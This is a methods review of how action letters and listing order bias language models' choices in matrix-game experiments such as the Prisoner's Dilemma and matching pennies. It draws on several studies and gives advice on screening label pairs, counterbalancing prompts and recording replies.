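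GPT-3.5-turbo's bias appeared to come from the letter tokens. For each letter, Zheng and colleagues took the questions whose correct answer had that letter and calculated the share that the model got right. They measured bias as the standard deviation of these shares. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters.

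Removing the letters does not perfectly separate letter bias from position bias, because choosing an option by its text is a different task from choosing a letter. Position also mattered for some models. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias without letters, and Llama-2-70B's bias grew slightly on two of the three question sets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-70B's letter and position biases may have been counteracting each other. In a matrix game that always lists A first, a preference for B and a preference for the first position could likewise cancel and make the model look unbiased.

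Changing the symbols did not remove the bias either. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo's bias measure was 3.8 with the numbers 1 to 4, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. Zheng and colleagues also developed a correction that estimates and removes the model's prior preference for certain symbols, discussed later with the other remedies.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) found labelling effects in models' survey answers. Survey questions resemble many matrix games more closely than exam questions do, because they often have no correct answer to outweigh a preference for a letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) cites their work and that of Zheng and colleagues as evidence that models can favour "option A". It also notes that such studies examined only the first token of a reply, so it remains open whether answers written out in full are equally sensitive, though this does not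 affect immediate answers.

### The letter A in repeated games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of a letter preference in matrix games. Models played repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chose A with a fixed probability. The prompt included the payoffs and the moves of earlier rounds but not this probability, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The team drew the payoffs at random, so A and B were equally likely to be the better action.

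They also trained a probe, a linear formula that estimates the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity just before it answers. They used this estimate, which they call the model's internal belief, to calculate which action would earn the most on average, and then checked how much probability the model gave that action.

When the better action was A, Llama 3.1 70B often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the better action was B, the probability the model gave it was much lower and varied widely across the 1,000 games. The calculation is the same for both actions, so this asymmetry must come from their names or their positions in the prompt.

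Sobotka and colleagues listed B before A to separate the effect of the letter from the effect of being listed first. The excess probability stayed with A, so the letter was the cause. But A is also the first letter of the alphabet and the usual name for a first option, so the test does not show which feature of the letter produces the preference.

Another test replaced the labels with Z and Y. The probes worked about as well as before, which suggests that the models' information about their opponents doesn't depend on the letters. However, Sobotka and colleagues report only the accuracy of the estimates for these runs, not how often the models chose Z or Y.

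The bias shrank when the team wrote the decoded belief about the opponent into the prompt. Llama then gave more probability to the better action when it was called B. The added sentence may have strengthened the payoff term in the sum, weakened the letter term, or both. An experimenter could tell these apart by keeping the sentence and giving both actions the same payoffs. If the preference for A returned in full, the sentence had only strengthened the payoff term.

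A smaller letter bias did not reliably lead to better play. Stating the belief did not consistently increase the points scored. Sobotka and colleagues treat the letter bias as only a partial explanation for the models' poor choices.

They found a different pattern in newer models. GPT-5.4 mini, answering without written reasoning, tended to choose B. They report no results for this model with the options reversed, so it may have preferred either the letter B or the second position. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in writing first and showed little of the bias. Claude's reasoning usually included a prediction of the opponent's move, much like the sentence that had helped Llama.

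### How far a change of letters can move the starting point

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) deliberately used letter preferences in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. To study whether one model can influence how another learns during repeated games, they needed opponents with different initial tendencies. They created these opponents from a single small model, gemma-2-2b-it, by changing only the letters that named its actions.

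The team screened all 325 pairs of the 26 capital letters. For each game, they looked for pairs that gave the first-listed action a probability near 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. They measured this probability in five prompts, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and selected the pair that came closest to the target on average.

The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. In Chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and both do worst when neither swerves. The first letter of each pair below stands for cooperation, heads or swerving.

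| Game | Letters | Target | First round | Range after an earlier round | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | H, K | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68–0.89 | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | N, Y | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.87 | 0.66 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | I, X | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.21–0.75 | 0.33 |
| Matching pennies | S, Y | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.73 |
| Matching pennies | N, Y | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.52 |
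| Matching pennies | N, M | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.13–0.36 | 0.23 |
| Chicken | T, K | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chicken | N, M | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.50 |
| Chicken | T, F | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02–0.47 | 0.26 |

In the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model cooperated with probability 0.12 when the actions were called I and X, and 0.68 when they were called N and Y, with the same payoffs and listing order. In matching pennies, the probability of choosing heads in the first round ranged from 0.30 to 0.71 across label pairs. Heads was always listed first, so a fixed position bias can't explain this difference.

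These figures also show the limits of the log-odds sum. If each pair had one fixed letter term, replacing N and Y with H and K would shift the log-odds of cooperation by the same amount in all five prompts. But the shift was about +2.6 after mutual cooperation and about −0.5 after mutual defection. With H and K, the model was more cooperative after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection, but with N and Y it was less cooperative. An experimenter who used only one pair could easily mistake the letters' effect for the model's reaction to its opponent. So the sum is best treated as an approximation for one prompt at a time.

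The letters also affected what the models learned. In one version of Chicken, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of the model against each other and gave only one a running count of earlier outcomes. When both copies used the letters S and G, the better-informed copy got the better result in four of five runs. When the researchers changed the other copy's letters to N and M, the better-informed copy got the worse result in every run. They concluded that the apparent benefit of the extra information came from the players' initial tendencies.

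These results come from one model with about two billion parameters, answering immediately, so larger models may well react less strongly. But the search shows how easily a choice of letters can produce an accidental result.

### Screening label pairs before the experiment

Screening starts with tokenization, which is how a model's text is split into tokens. Each label should be a single token in the exact form the model will produce, because a letter with a space before it can be a different token from the same letter without one. The two labels must also differ in their first token. If the model has to answer "Option J" or "Option F", the first token of the reply doesn't show which one it chose. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave each action a one-token label and counted every other reply as illegal, which also makes it easy to see when a label causes invalid answers.

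The next step is to offer the labels in a game where both actions pay the same, for example:

"You and another player each choose J or F. Both J: 3 points each. You J, they F: 3 points each. You F, they J: 3 points each. Both F: 3 points each. Reply with only J or F."

The payoffs give no reason to choose either letter, so the payoff term should be zero. Two prompts are enough, one with J first and one with F first, because exchanging the actions behind the letters would change nothing. Half the sum of the two log-odds of answering J is the letter term, and half the difference is the position term. If the model answers J with probability 0.80 when J comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the letter term is 0.90 and the position term is 0.49. Without any position bias, a model with this letter preference would answer J about 71 percent of the time.

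If the model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the experimenter has to estimate them from repeated answers at temperature 1. With 400 answers per prompt, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

The experimenter should run this test on several pairs, including some without A, B or the initials of well-known actions. When the rates come from samples, a pair may appear most balanced only by luck. A pair with a true split of 60 to 40 has about an 18 percent chance of landing between 45 and 55 in a sample of 100 answers, so among many pairs, some will probably look more balanced than they are. The experimenter should test the selected pairs again with new answers and keep at least three for the experiment, because a result that holds for all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

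Every model needs its own screening. Llama 3.1 70B favoured A in the games where GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B, and Foster's letter gaps, covered below with listing order, are another reason to test models separately. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among different-sized models from the same family, trained on the same data. A pair of labels that worked for one version of a model may also fail for the next.

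A balanced pair can also become unbalanced when the prompt changes, because the probability of a letter depends on all the text before it. The record of earlier rounds repeats the labels, and worked examples can favour one of them. Llama-30B tended to avoid C on exam questions when given no examples, but favoured it when given five. Layout may matter too. When Garcia Segura and colleagues put the payoffs in a table instead of a sentence, the models' initial play changed considerably, especially in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the letters stayed the same. The table may have changed how the models interpreted the payoffs as well as how they treated the letters.

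The screening prompt should copy the real experiment's wording, layout, history and reply instruction, and change only the payoffs. A model may still treat the letters differently when it has payoffs to compare, so even if a pair passes screening, each letter must label each action equally often in the experiment.

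## Listing the options and the players in a different order

Even with well-chosen letters, a prompt has to mention one action before the other. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the letter A wherever it appeared in the list, but many other models favour either the first or the second action listed. Which one they favour, and how strongly, depends on the model, the payoffs and whether the model reasons before it answers.

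### Opposite biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Herr and colleagues tested four models in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each game they wrote 16 versions of a prompt by combining two listing orders, two assignments of the letters A and B to the actions, and four pairs of instructions. In each pair, they told the model whether to prioritise its own gain or the common gain, and which of the two the other player prioritised. They ran each version 100 times, both when asking for the answer alone and when asking the model to reason step by step first.

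The order was reversed throughout the prompt, including the sentence that introduced the actions, the payoff sentences and the instruction on how to answer. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose A, with A listed first before the arrow and B listed first after it. A falling number means the model favoured the option listed first, and a rising number means it favoured the one listed second.

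| Model | Stag Hunt, immediate | Stag Hunt, reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, immediate | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67 → 0 | 53 → 36 | 66 → 0 | 57 → 51 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 26 → 46 | 36 → 53 | 25 → 15 | 37 → 59 |
| GPT-4o | 25 → 74 | 27 → 57 | 31 → 75 | 25 → 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 50 | 42 → 63 | 100 → 50 | 49 → 52 |

GPT-3.5 favoured the first option and GPT-4o the second, although both came from the same company. If an experimenter always lists cooperation first, that order will tend to raise one model's cooperation rate and lower the other's. The two models could then seem to differ in cooperativeness when they differ only in position bias.

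The bias also changed with the aim the models were given. Judging by the averages Herr and colleagues report for each instruction, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B chose the first-listed action in practically every immediate answer, whatever its payoff, when told to prioritise the common gain. When told to prioritise its own gain, Llama-3-8B answered A every time in both orders, which shows a preference for the letter instead of the position.

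Reasoning had mixed effects. For GPT-3.5, it reduced the difference between the two orders from 67 to 17 percentage points in the Stag Hunt and from 66 to 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Llama-3-8B went from favouring the first option to favouring the second, but less strongly. GPT-4o's difference shrank in the Stag Hunt but hardly changed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4-Turbo went from favouring the first option by 10 points to favouring the second by 22.

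Herr and colleagues conclude that reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo more biased and the other three models less biased. That conclusion combines the effects of order, payoffs and instructions, and reasoning barely changed GPT-4-Turbo's order effect in the Stag Hunt. They also measure the strength of a bias by its statistical significance, which grows with the number of repetitions, so the percentages in the table are a better guide to its size.

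The team also tested adding the name of the game to GPT-4o's prompts, running each version 20 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the order effect disappeared from immediate answers. GPT-4o chose A half the time in either order, compared with 36 and 75 percent in the same test without the name. When the model reasoned first, the difference fell from 39 points to 2. In the Stag Hunt, adding the name reduced the effect on immediate answers from 51 points to 26, but didn't reduce it when the model reasoned first.

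The team attributes this to GPT-4o relying on what it remembered about the named games. Its immediate answers in the Prisoner's Dilemma fit a simple rule of cooperating when told to value the common gain and defecting otherwise. Memory may help less in the Stag Hunt, which has two equilibria and no single well-known answer. Adding the name is also a risky remedy, because naming the game in Ong's experiment was associated with models following the word "cooperate" even when the payoffs favored the other action. The labels A and B did not show which action was cooperative, so GPT-4o had to work that out from the payoffs.

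### A matching game with one prize that changes

Much more recently, Foster tested six models on asymmetric matching pennies. He balanced the letter labels and listing positions in his prompts because earlier studies had found that both can influence a model. His sources on position include *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which he wrote with Joy Buchanan. He cites *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models* (2025), by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia, on labels.

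The game has two roles, Row and Column. Row earns more when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column earns more when they don't. The payoffs below are for a base prize of $100, with Row's listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $100 × k, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8, and it changes only Row's prize when Top meets Left.

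Let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. Column expects 100p + 200(1 − p) dollars from Left and 200p + 100(1 − p) from Right, which are equal only if p = 1/2. Row expects 100kq + 100(1 − q) from Top and 100q + 200(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal only if q = 1/k. If either player chose one action more often than this, the other could profit from it. So in equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever its own prize is, while Column plays Left with probability 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on k.

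The k = 2 version is the one discussed earlier, in which the payoffs give neither player a reason to prefer one action. At k = 4 and k = 8, Top is tempting because it offers Row the largest payoff in the game, even though in equilibrium Row still chooses it only half the time.

Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning played with immediate answers and also with written reasoning. Foster could run these models on his own hardware because their developers have released the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash played only with reasoning. The prompt listed both players' earnings for every outcome, though no money was paid out. It didn't name the game, mention randomising or tell the model to maximise its earnings.

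Every model played both roles with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. Foster used 12 prompt variants, built from three pairs of letters, and started a new conversation for every decision. He collected 40 valid replies per variant from each of the first three models, for a total of 12 × 3 × 40 = 1,440 replies for each role and value of k. He collected 10 per variant from each of the other three, or 360 in total. Each letter named each action and appeared in each position equally often, so a model without position bias would choose the first-listed action in about 50 percent of replies.

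### Immediate answers

With immediate answers, Gemma chose the first-listed action in 78.4 percent of replies, Qwen in 58.7 percent and Nemotron in 49.9 percent. Nemotron's choices depended heavily on the letters used as action names, although its 49.9 percent looks unbiased. It chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was called Z than when it was called W. Qwen chose an action 29 points less often when it was called J than when it was called F, and favoured K over Q by about as much. Gemma favoured Q over K by 23 points.

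The overall shares don't show how much the effect of order depends on the payoffs. The next table gives the average percentage of the time each model chose Top when playing as Row, using Foster's results for the $100 base prize. The number before each arrow is for Top listed first, and the number after it is for Top listed second.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, immediate | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 85 |
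| Qwen3.8, immediate | 86 → 12 | 66 → 68 | 63 → 72 |
| Nemotron 3.5, immediate | 56 → 47 | 53 → 55 | 46 → 60 |
| Gemma 4, reasoning | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | 100 → 1 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 100 |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning | 100 → 0 | 100 → 91 | 100 → 93 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 98 → 0 | 100 → 95 | 92 → 93 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning | 98 → 2 | 97 → 95 | 98 → 97 |
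| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoning | 98 → 0 | 73 → 50 | 100 → 97 |

Gemma's immediate answers behave much like the log-odds sum in the previous section. At k = 2 and k = 4, the position term determined every choice in these prompts. At k = 8, the effect of the larger prize usually outweighed the position term, and Gemma chose Top in most prompts even when Top came second. Someone who tested Gemma only at k = 4 would conclude that it always plays Top if Top was listed first, and that it never does if Top was listed second.

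Qwen's position bias was strong at k = 2 but absent from its Row choices at k = 4. Its overall figure of 58.7 percent therefore combines games in which order mattered a lot with games in which it hardly mattered. Order effects can be limited to close choices even when a model doesn't write out its reasoning.

Raising the temperature did little to remove the bias. Gemma chose the first-listed option 79.0 percent of the time at temperature 0.25 and 77.7 percent at 1.5. Qwen's rate fell from 64.6 percent at 0.25 to 57.4 percent at 1.25.

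### What written reasoning changes

When the models reasoned before choosing as Row at k = 2, they nearly always picked whichever action was listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432. The other three models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Reasoning can therefore strengthen position bias when the payoffs don't determine the choice. At the $100 prize, it raised the share of first-listed choices from 87 to 99 percent for Qwen and from 55 to almost 100 percent for Nemotron.

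Across both orders, each model chose Top about half the time at k = 2, as the equilibrium requires. But each model almost always gave the same answer to a given prompt, so it wasn't mixing. An opponent who knew the listing order could have predicted its moves and exploited them.

At k = 4 and k = 8, order had little influence on most Row choices. The models still played far from equilibrium at k = 8, choosing Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies when the equilibrium share is one half. In the human experiment that inspired the game, 96 percent of Row participants also chose Top. With a larger prize available, the models responded to their own payoffs rather than to the order.

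Gemini at k = 4 is a partial exception. Its replies were more evenly split than the other models', with Top chosen in 64 percent of them across the three base prizes. At $100 it chose Top in 73 percent of replies when Top came first and 50 percent when it came second. This fits the idea that order matters when a model's choices are split, even if the payoffs differ. The evidence is modest because it comes from 60 replies in each order for one of many combinations of model and game.

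The Column role shows why a choice that is close for the model may not be close for a game theorist. Nemotron chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its Column replies with reasoning, and this pattern held at k = 2, k = 4 and k = 8. Column's own prizes don't change with k, so a Column player who assumes that Row is equally likely to choose either action expects $150 from both Left and Right, however large Row's prize becomes.

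Other models often avoided this tie by predicting that the large prize would draw Row to Top, which makes Right the better choice. Gemini always chose Right as Column at k = 4 and k = 8, and Qwen did so in about 98 percent of replies. They may have avoided Nemotron's bias because they predicted the opponent's move differently, rather than because they responded differently to listing order.

In this game, written reasoning had a much clearer effect on letter preferences. Nemotron's 48-point gap between Z and W shrank to 5 points, and Qwen's 29-point gap between F and J shrank to about 5. With reasoning, none of the six models had a gap of more than about 6 points for any pair. Reasoning also largely confined position bias to near-ties, where it remained very strong.

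These results compare replies with and without reasoning, so they don't show whether longer reasoning produces more position bias. Testing that would require varying the amount of reasoning allowed while keeping the game and prompt the same. Comparing long and short replies wouldn't be enough, because a model may write more when the choice is close, which is also when order matters most.

The direction of the bias can also change between tasks, so a position bias measured in one task is a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in another. In a second experiment, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models to choose a named letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise. At a probability of one half, Gemma with reasoning chose the named letter in 45 percent of replies when it was listed first and 95 percent when it was listed second. Gemma therefore took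 the second option about three quarters of the time, although it had always taken the first as Row at k = 2. Gemini also favoured the second option in this task.

### Other things that have an order

Foster and Herr and colleagues reverse the list of actions, the payoff lines and the closing instruction together, so their results can't show which reversal caused an effect.

Ferraz and colleagues reverse only the order of the two options in the final question, so their design can isolate the effect of that order. It could matter a good deal for immediate answers, because the final question is often the last place the letters appear before the reply. A bias measured this way is not directly comparable with Foster's, since a model's choices might depend on the order of the payoffs but not on the order in the final question, or the reverse.

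Herr and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether the sequence of payoff lines matters. They also gave GPT-4o the games as bullet points and as computer code. Both versions put the two outcomes with unequal choices next to each other, whereas the original prompt separated them. In immediate answers to the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original prompt, GPT-4o chose A in 36 percent of runs when A came first and 75 percent when it came second. The figures were 25 and 63 percent with bullet points, and 66 and 58 percent with code. The bullet points and the code listed the outcomes in the same sequence, so the format must have caused at least part of the difference between them. Neither version tests the sequence by itself, because both also changed the format.

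In Foster's design, the first payoff line at k = 2 always shows Row's larger prize and Column's smaller one, whichever option comes first. This could help explain why Row players almost always chose the first-listed action while Column players chose it less often. Row players may have favored that action because the first line paid them well. With reasoning and a $100 prize, the share of Column players choosing the first-listed action ranged from 58 percent for Gemini to 100 percent for Nemotron.

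Another explanation is that players in both roles predicted that their opponent would choose the first option. Row's best response would then be to match by choosing the first option too, while Column's would be to choose the second. Rearranging the four payoff lines without changing the list of actions would help distinguish these explanations. If Row's preference weakened when the first line gave it a lower payoff, the order of the lines would be at least partly responsible.

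For each outcome, a prompt can state either the model's payoff or the other player's payoff first. Foster and Herr et al. both state the model's payoff first, so neither measures the effect of the order. The order might affect cooperation if a model gives more weight to the payoff it reads first. To test this, an experimenter could replace "you earn 0 points and they earn 5" with "they earn 5 points and you earn 0" throughout, leaving the actions and outcomes in the same order.

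**Player numbering.** Sobotka and colleagues address the model as "you" and call its opponent "Player 1". Foster's prompts and those of Herr and colleagues don't number the players. None of these prompts tests the effect of switching the model between Player 1 and Player 2. Foster's comparison between Row and Column can't measure this effect either, because the two roles have different payoffs and the prompt never uses those names.

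The Prisoner's Dilemma allows a simple test of player order because both players face the same payoffs. The experimenter can tell the model that it is Player 1 in half the prompts and Player 2 in the other half, and keep everything else the same. In a game with unequal roles, the experimenter must also swap the two players' payoffs so that changing the model's player number doesn't change its strategic position.

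**The order of earlier rounds.** Repeated games add a history to the prompt, and its order can be informative. For example, an opponent who defected first and then cooperated may have changed strategy. But Sobotka and colleagues used opponents whose choices didn't depend on earlier rounds, so a move's position in the history didn't help predict the next move. In round 15, their probes still recovered the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity more easily than the moves in between.

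This result is about what the model represents, and doesn't show that early or recent moves influenced its choices more. Weighting moves by when they occurred would also be understandable, since the prompt warned that players might adapt their strategies. To test whether the order of moves affects choices, an experimenter could shuffle the rounds of a history and tell the model that the opponent's probabilities are fixed.

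### Why the order has an effect

Order matters partly because language models usually process text in sequence, so a model can draw on the first option while processing the second, but not the reverse. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) studied order sensitivity in decision models, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. They tested ten existing systems on tasks such as exam questions and web navigation.

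All ten systems were sensitive to order. On a difficult set of exam questions, the share that a system answered correctly in every tested order was 13.5 to 64.2 percent below its average accuracy. Order sensitivity also grew with the number of options. For OpenAI's decision system, this gap was 2.2 percent with 4 options and 55.8 percent with 151. A matrix game may have only two actions, but Foster's results at k = 2 show that order can have a very large effect even with two options.

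The team then changed a model of their own so that it processed each option in a separate branch, which could draw on the question but not on the other options. The order of the options could therefore no longer affect the answer. Without retraining, average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. This is good evidence that processing options in sequence makes the bias possible, but it doesn't explain why one model favours the first place and another the second. A matrix game is also harder to divide into branches, because every payoff depends on both players' actions and the opponent's actions still need an order.

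Training data may determine which position a model favours. If the best answer often comes first in the training text, the model could learn to favour the first position. Liu and colleagues avoided this imbalance in training their own model by spreading the correct answers evenly over all positions. Their model was still sensitive to order, and showing it the training questions in new random orders had little effect. An imbalance at this stage of training therefore can't be the whole cause. The model might already have acquired the bias from earlier training text.

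Herr and colleagues' results suggest that Llama-3-8B's position bias originated before the model was trained to follow instructions. Before this training, the listing order was the main influence on its choices. Afterward, the instructions about the players' aims mattered about as much as the order, and the biases were weaker overall. Neither study identifies what in the earlier training text would produce a preference for a particular position.

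For models that reason first, the best-supported explanation is that they use the order to break ties. Foster searched the reasoning for forms of the word "arbitrary". The share of Row replies containing one was 98.5 percent at k = 2 and 70.4 percent at k = 8 for Qwen, 96.5 and 36.2 percent for Nemotron, and 41.0 and 1.2 percent for Gemma. Mentioning the word doesn't prove that a model chose arbitrarily, but it appeared most often where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action.

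An experiment with a random-number tool gives stronger support. Foster told the models that they could request random numbers and use them however they liked. All six used the tool in at least 96 percent of decisions at k = 2. Two replies to the same Row prompt then agreed only about half the time, compared with 94 to 100 percent without the tool, so the order no longer decided the answer. These models seem to take the first option at a tie when they have no better way to choose. Some of the change may have come from the offer of the tool, which could itself have suggested randomising.

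Herr and colleagues attribute the biases to limited reasoning ability and expect better reasoning to resolve them. Foster's results make this unlikely for ties, because a model that correctly works out that two actions are equally good still has to name one. He sampled replies from k = 4 and k = 8, and every one he read from Gemma and Qwen correctly worked out the equilibrium before arguing for a single action. One of Gemma's replies described the equilibrium as flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

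## Building a counterbalanced set of prompts

The direction of a position bias can change from one task to another, so an experimenter can't measure it once and subtract it from later results. A counterbalanced set of prompts, in which each action appears equally often with every label and in every position, is safer. A letter preference or a position bias then raises the cooperation rate in some prompts and lowers it in others, and the effects largely cancel in the average.

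### From the payoff table to twelve prompts

The experimenter starts with the payoff table and gives each action a code that never appears in a prompt. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma, the codes can be "coop" and "defect". The analysis uses only these codes, so the meaning of an answer doesn't depend on which letter the model produced.

The next step is to choose the label pairs. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used F and J in their main experiments and X and Q or R and H in later checks. They picked letters that occur about equally often in English. Matching letters by frequency is a sensible starting point, but Qwen's preference for F over J shows that such pairs still need the screening described earlier.

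The experimenter then crosses the letter assignments with the listing orders. Each pair of letters can be assigned to the two actions in two ways, and each assignment allows two orders. Three pairs therefore give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 prompt variants. Foster used this design with the pairs J and F, K and Q, and W and Z.

The other player's actions need labels too. Foster takes them from a different pair and assigns and orders them in parallel with the model's own. Here are the four variants for K and Q in the example Prisoner's Dilemma, with W and Z for the other player.

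1. K cooperates and comes first: "You choose K or Q. The other player chooses W or Z. You K, they W: 3 points each. You K, they Z: 0 for you, 5 for them. You Q, they W: 5 for you, 0 for them. You Q, they Z: 1 point each. Reply with only K or Q."
2. K cooperates and comes second: "You choose Q or K. The other player chooses Z or W. You Q, they Z: 1 point each. You Q, they W: 5 for you, 0 for them. You K, they Z: 0 for you, 5 for them. You K, they W: 3 points each. Reply with only Q or K."
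3. Q cooperates and comes second: "You choose K or Q. The other player chooses W or Z. You K, they W: 1 point each. You K, they Z: 5 for you, 0 for them. You Q, they W: 0 for you, 5 for them. You Q, they Z: 3 points each. Reply with only K or Q."
4. Q cooperates and comes first: "You choose Q or K. The other player chooses Z or W. You Q, they Z: 3 points each. You Q, they W: 0 for you, 5 for them. You K, they Z: 5 for you, 0 for them. You K, they W: 1 point each. Reply with only Q or K."

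Separate letters prevent the model from treating a shared letter as a kind of agreement between the players. But the first payoff line still always pairs the players' first options. To check whether this matters, the experimenter can reverse the order of the other player's letters, and reorder the payoff lines to match, for half the replies to each variant. With 40 replies per variant, 20 can use each order, so the check needs no extra replies.

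Some games have fewer distinct prompts than variants. In Foster's game at the lowest prize, the two actions are interchangeable, so a prompt in which J names Top and comes first is identical to one in which J names Bottom and comes first. The 12 variants therefore contain only six different prompts, each appearing twice.

### Recording what the model chose

After each reply, the experimenter converts the letter back to the action it named in that variant. The table shows how to record the reply K in the four prompts above.

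| Prompt | Cooperative letter | Listed first | Reply | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | K | K | coop |
| 2 | K | Q | K | coop |
| 3 | Q | K | K | defect |
| 4 | Q | Q | K | defect |

The conversion from labels to actions must come before any averaging, and the log should keep the prompt variant next to each action. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) gave a small Qwen model pairs of survey questions in both orders and measured how far the order changed the probability that the two answers disagreed. Kang used both possible assignments of the letters A and B to the answer options, and converted the letters to options before averaging the two assignments.

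Kang also reported each assignment separately. For 4 of the 13 question pairs with lettered answers, whether the disagreement probability counted as equal in the two orders depended on the assignment. In one pair, the change was −0.56 under one assignment and +0.92 under the other, so the average of 0.18 was far from both.

The log should also include the full prompt, the complete reply, the model version, the date and the settings. It should include invalid replies too, because they may be more common for some labels or games. Foster counted a reply as invalid if it was in the wrong format, gave a letter that the prompt did not offer, was a refusal to choose, or was cut off at the length limit. He collected replies until each variant had its quota of valid ones.

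Filling a quota keeps the variants balanced, but it can hide the fact that the discarded replies differ systematically from those kept. When Foster first limited Qwen's reasoning to 16,384 tokens, 285 of 3,024 replies hit the limit, nearly all of them in games with the larger prizes. Replacing them with shorter replies would have favoured cases where the model decided quickly. He doubled the limit instead, after which only 7 of 8,648 replies hit it.

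### Full crossing or random assignment

An experimenter can also draw a label pair, an assignment of labels to actions and an option order at random for each trial. Random draws balance the variants only on average, while full crossing balances them exactly. Suppose a model always answers K and a coin flip decides whether K means cooperation in each of 100 prompts. The measured cooperation rate will usually fall between 40 and 60 percent, whereas under full crossing it would be exactly 50 percent.

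Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. Most of the games lasted ten rounds. Affonso randomly assigned each trial one of six letter pairs (J and F, Q and X, R and H, Y and W, T and N, or P and M) and randomized the order of the options again every round.

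For 16 of the models, Affonso ran five trials against each opponent in each game. Five trials are too few to include all six pairs, and they can't be split evenly between two assignments. The other nine models, all frontier models, completed only one trial against each opponent in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they faced 13 programmed opponents, so each model completed about 13 trials. With six pairs and two assignments for each, that is about one trial for each of the 12 versions of the prompt, each against a different opponent.

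Affonso argues that label and order effects average out in both designs. This is reasonable for a rate that combines many games and opponents, but it is not true of a single combination, which has only one trial. If a frontier model cooperates more with one programmed opponent than with another, the letters drawn for those two games could be the reason.

Random assignment is more useful when an experiment varies many features. Reversing the other player's options separately turns 12 variants into 24. Varying the order of the payoff lines separately makes 48, and switching the model between Player 1 and Player 2 makes 96. A practical compromise is to include every combination of the letters and the order of the model's own options, and to set the remaining features at random within each variant.

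The order of the runs matters too. If all replies to one variant come on Monday and all replies to another on Thursday, a change to the provider's model in between will look like a label effect. Running all 12 variants once in shuffled order, then repeating the whole set, spreads any such change across all the variants.

### Letters and order in a repeated game

In a repeated game, the labels reappear in each new prompt as part of the game's history. For every round, Akata and colleagues built a new prompt from the rules, the history of earlier rounds and a request for the next choice. The history listed the lettered option each player had chosen and the points each had won. Affonso used the same structure.

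Changing only the order of the options between rounds keeps the history readable, because J still names the same action, but it affects how a position bias appears in the results. The table gives the expected results under two designs for a player who always chooses the first option and plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat. In one design, the order stays fixed throughout each game, and half the games list cooperation first. In the other, a coin flip sets the order in every round.

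| | Order fixed within a game | Order redrawn every round |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 50% | 50% |
| Both players cooperate | 50% | 27.5% |
| Player cooperates after the other cooperated | 90% | 50% |
| Player cooperates after the other defected | 0% | 50% |

With a fixed order, the player seems to reward cooperation and punish defection, although it ignores the history. This happens because tit-for-tat copies the player's previous move. When cooperation is listed first, both cooperate in all ten rounds. When defection is listed first, the player always defects, and tit-for-tat does too from the second round on.

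Affonso uses conditional rates like those in the last two rows to sort models into types, so redrawing the order every round is an advantage in that study. But redrawing also makes the position bias add random moves to the history. The opponent reacts to these moves and the model reads them in later rounds, which can lower mutual cooperation for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

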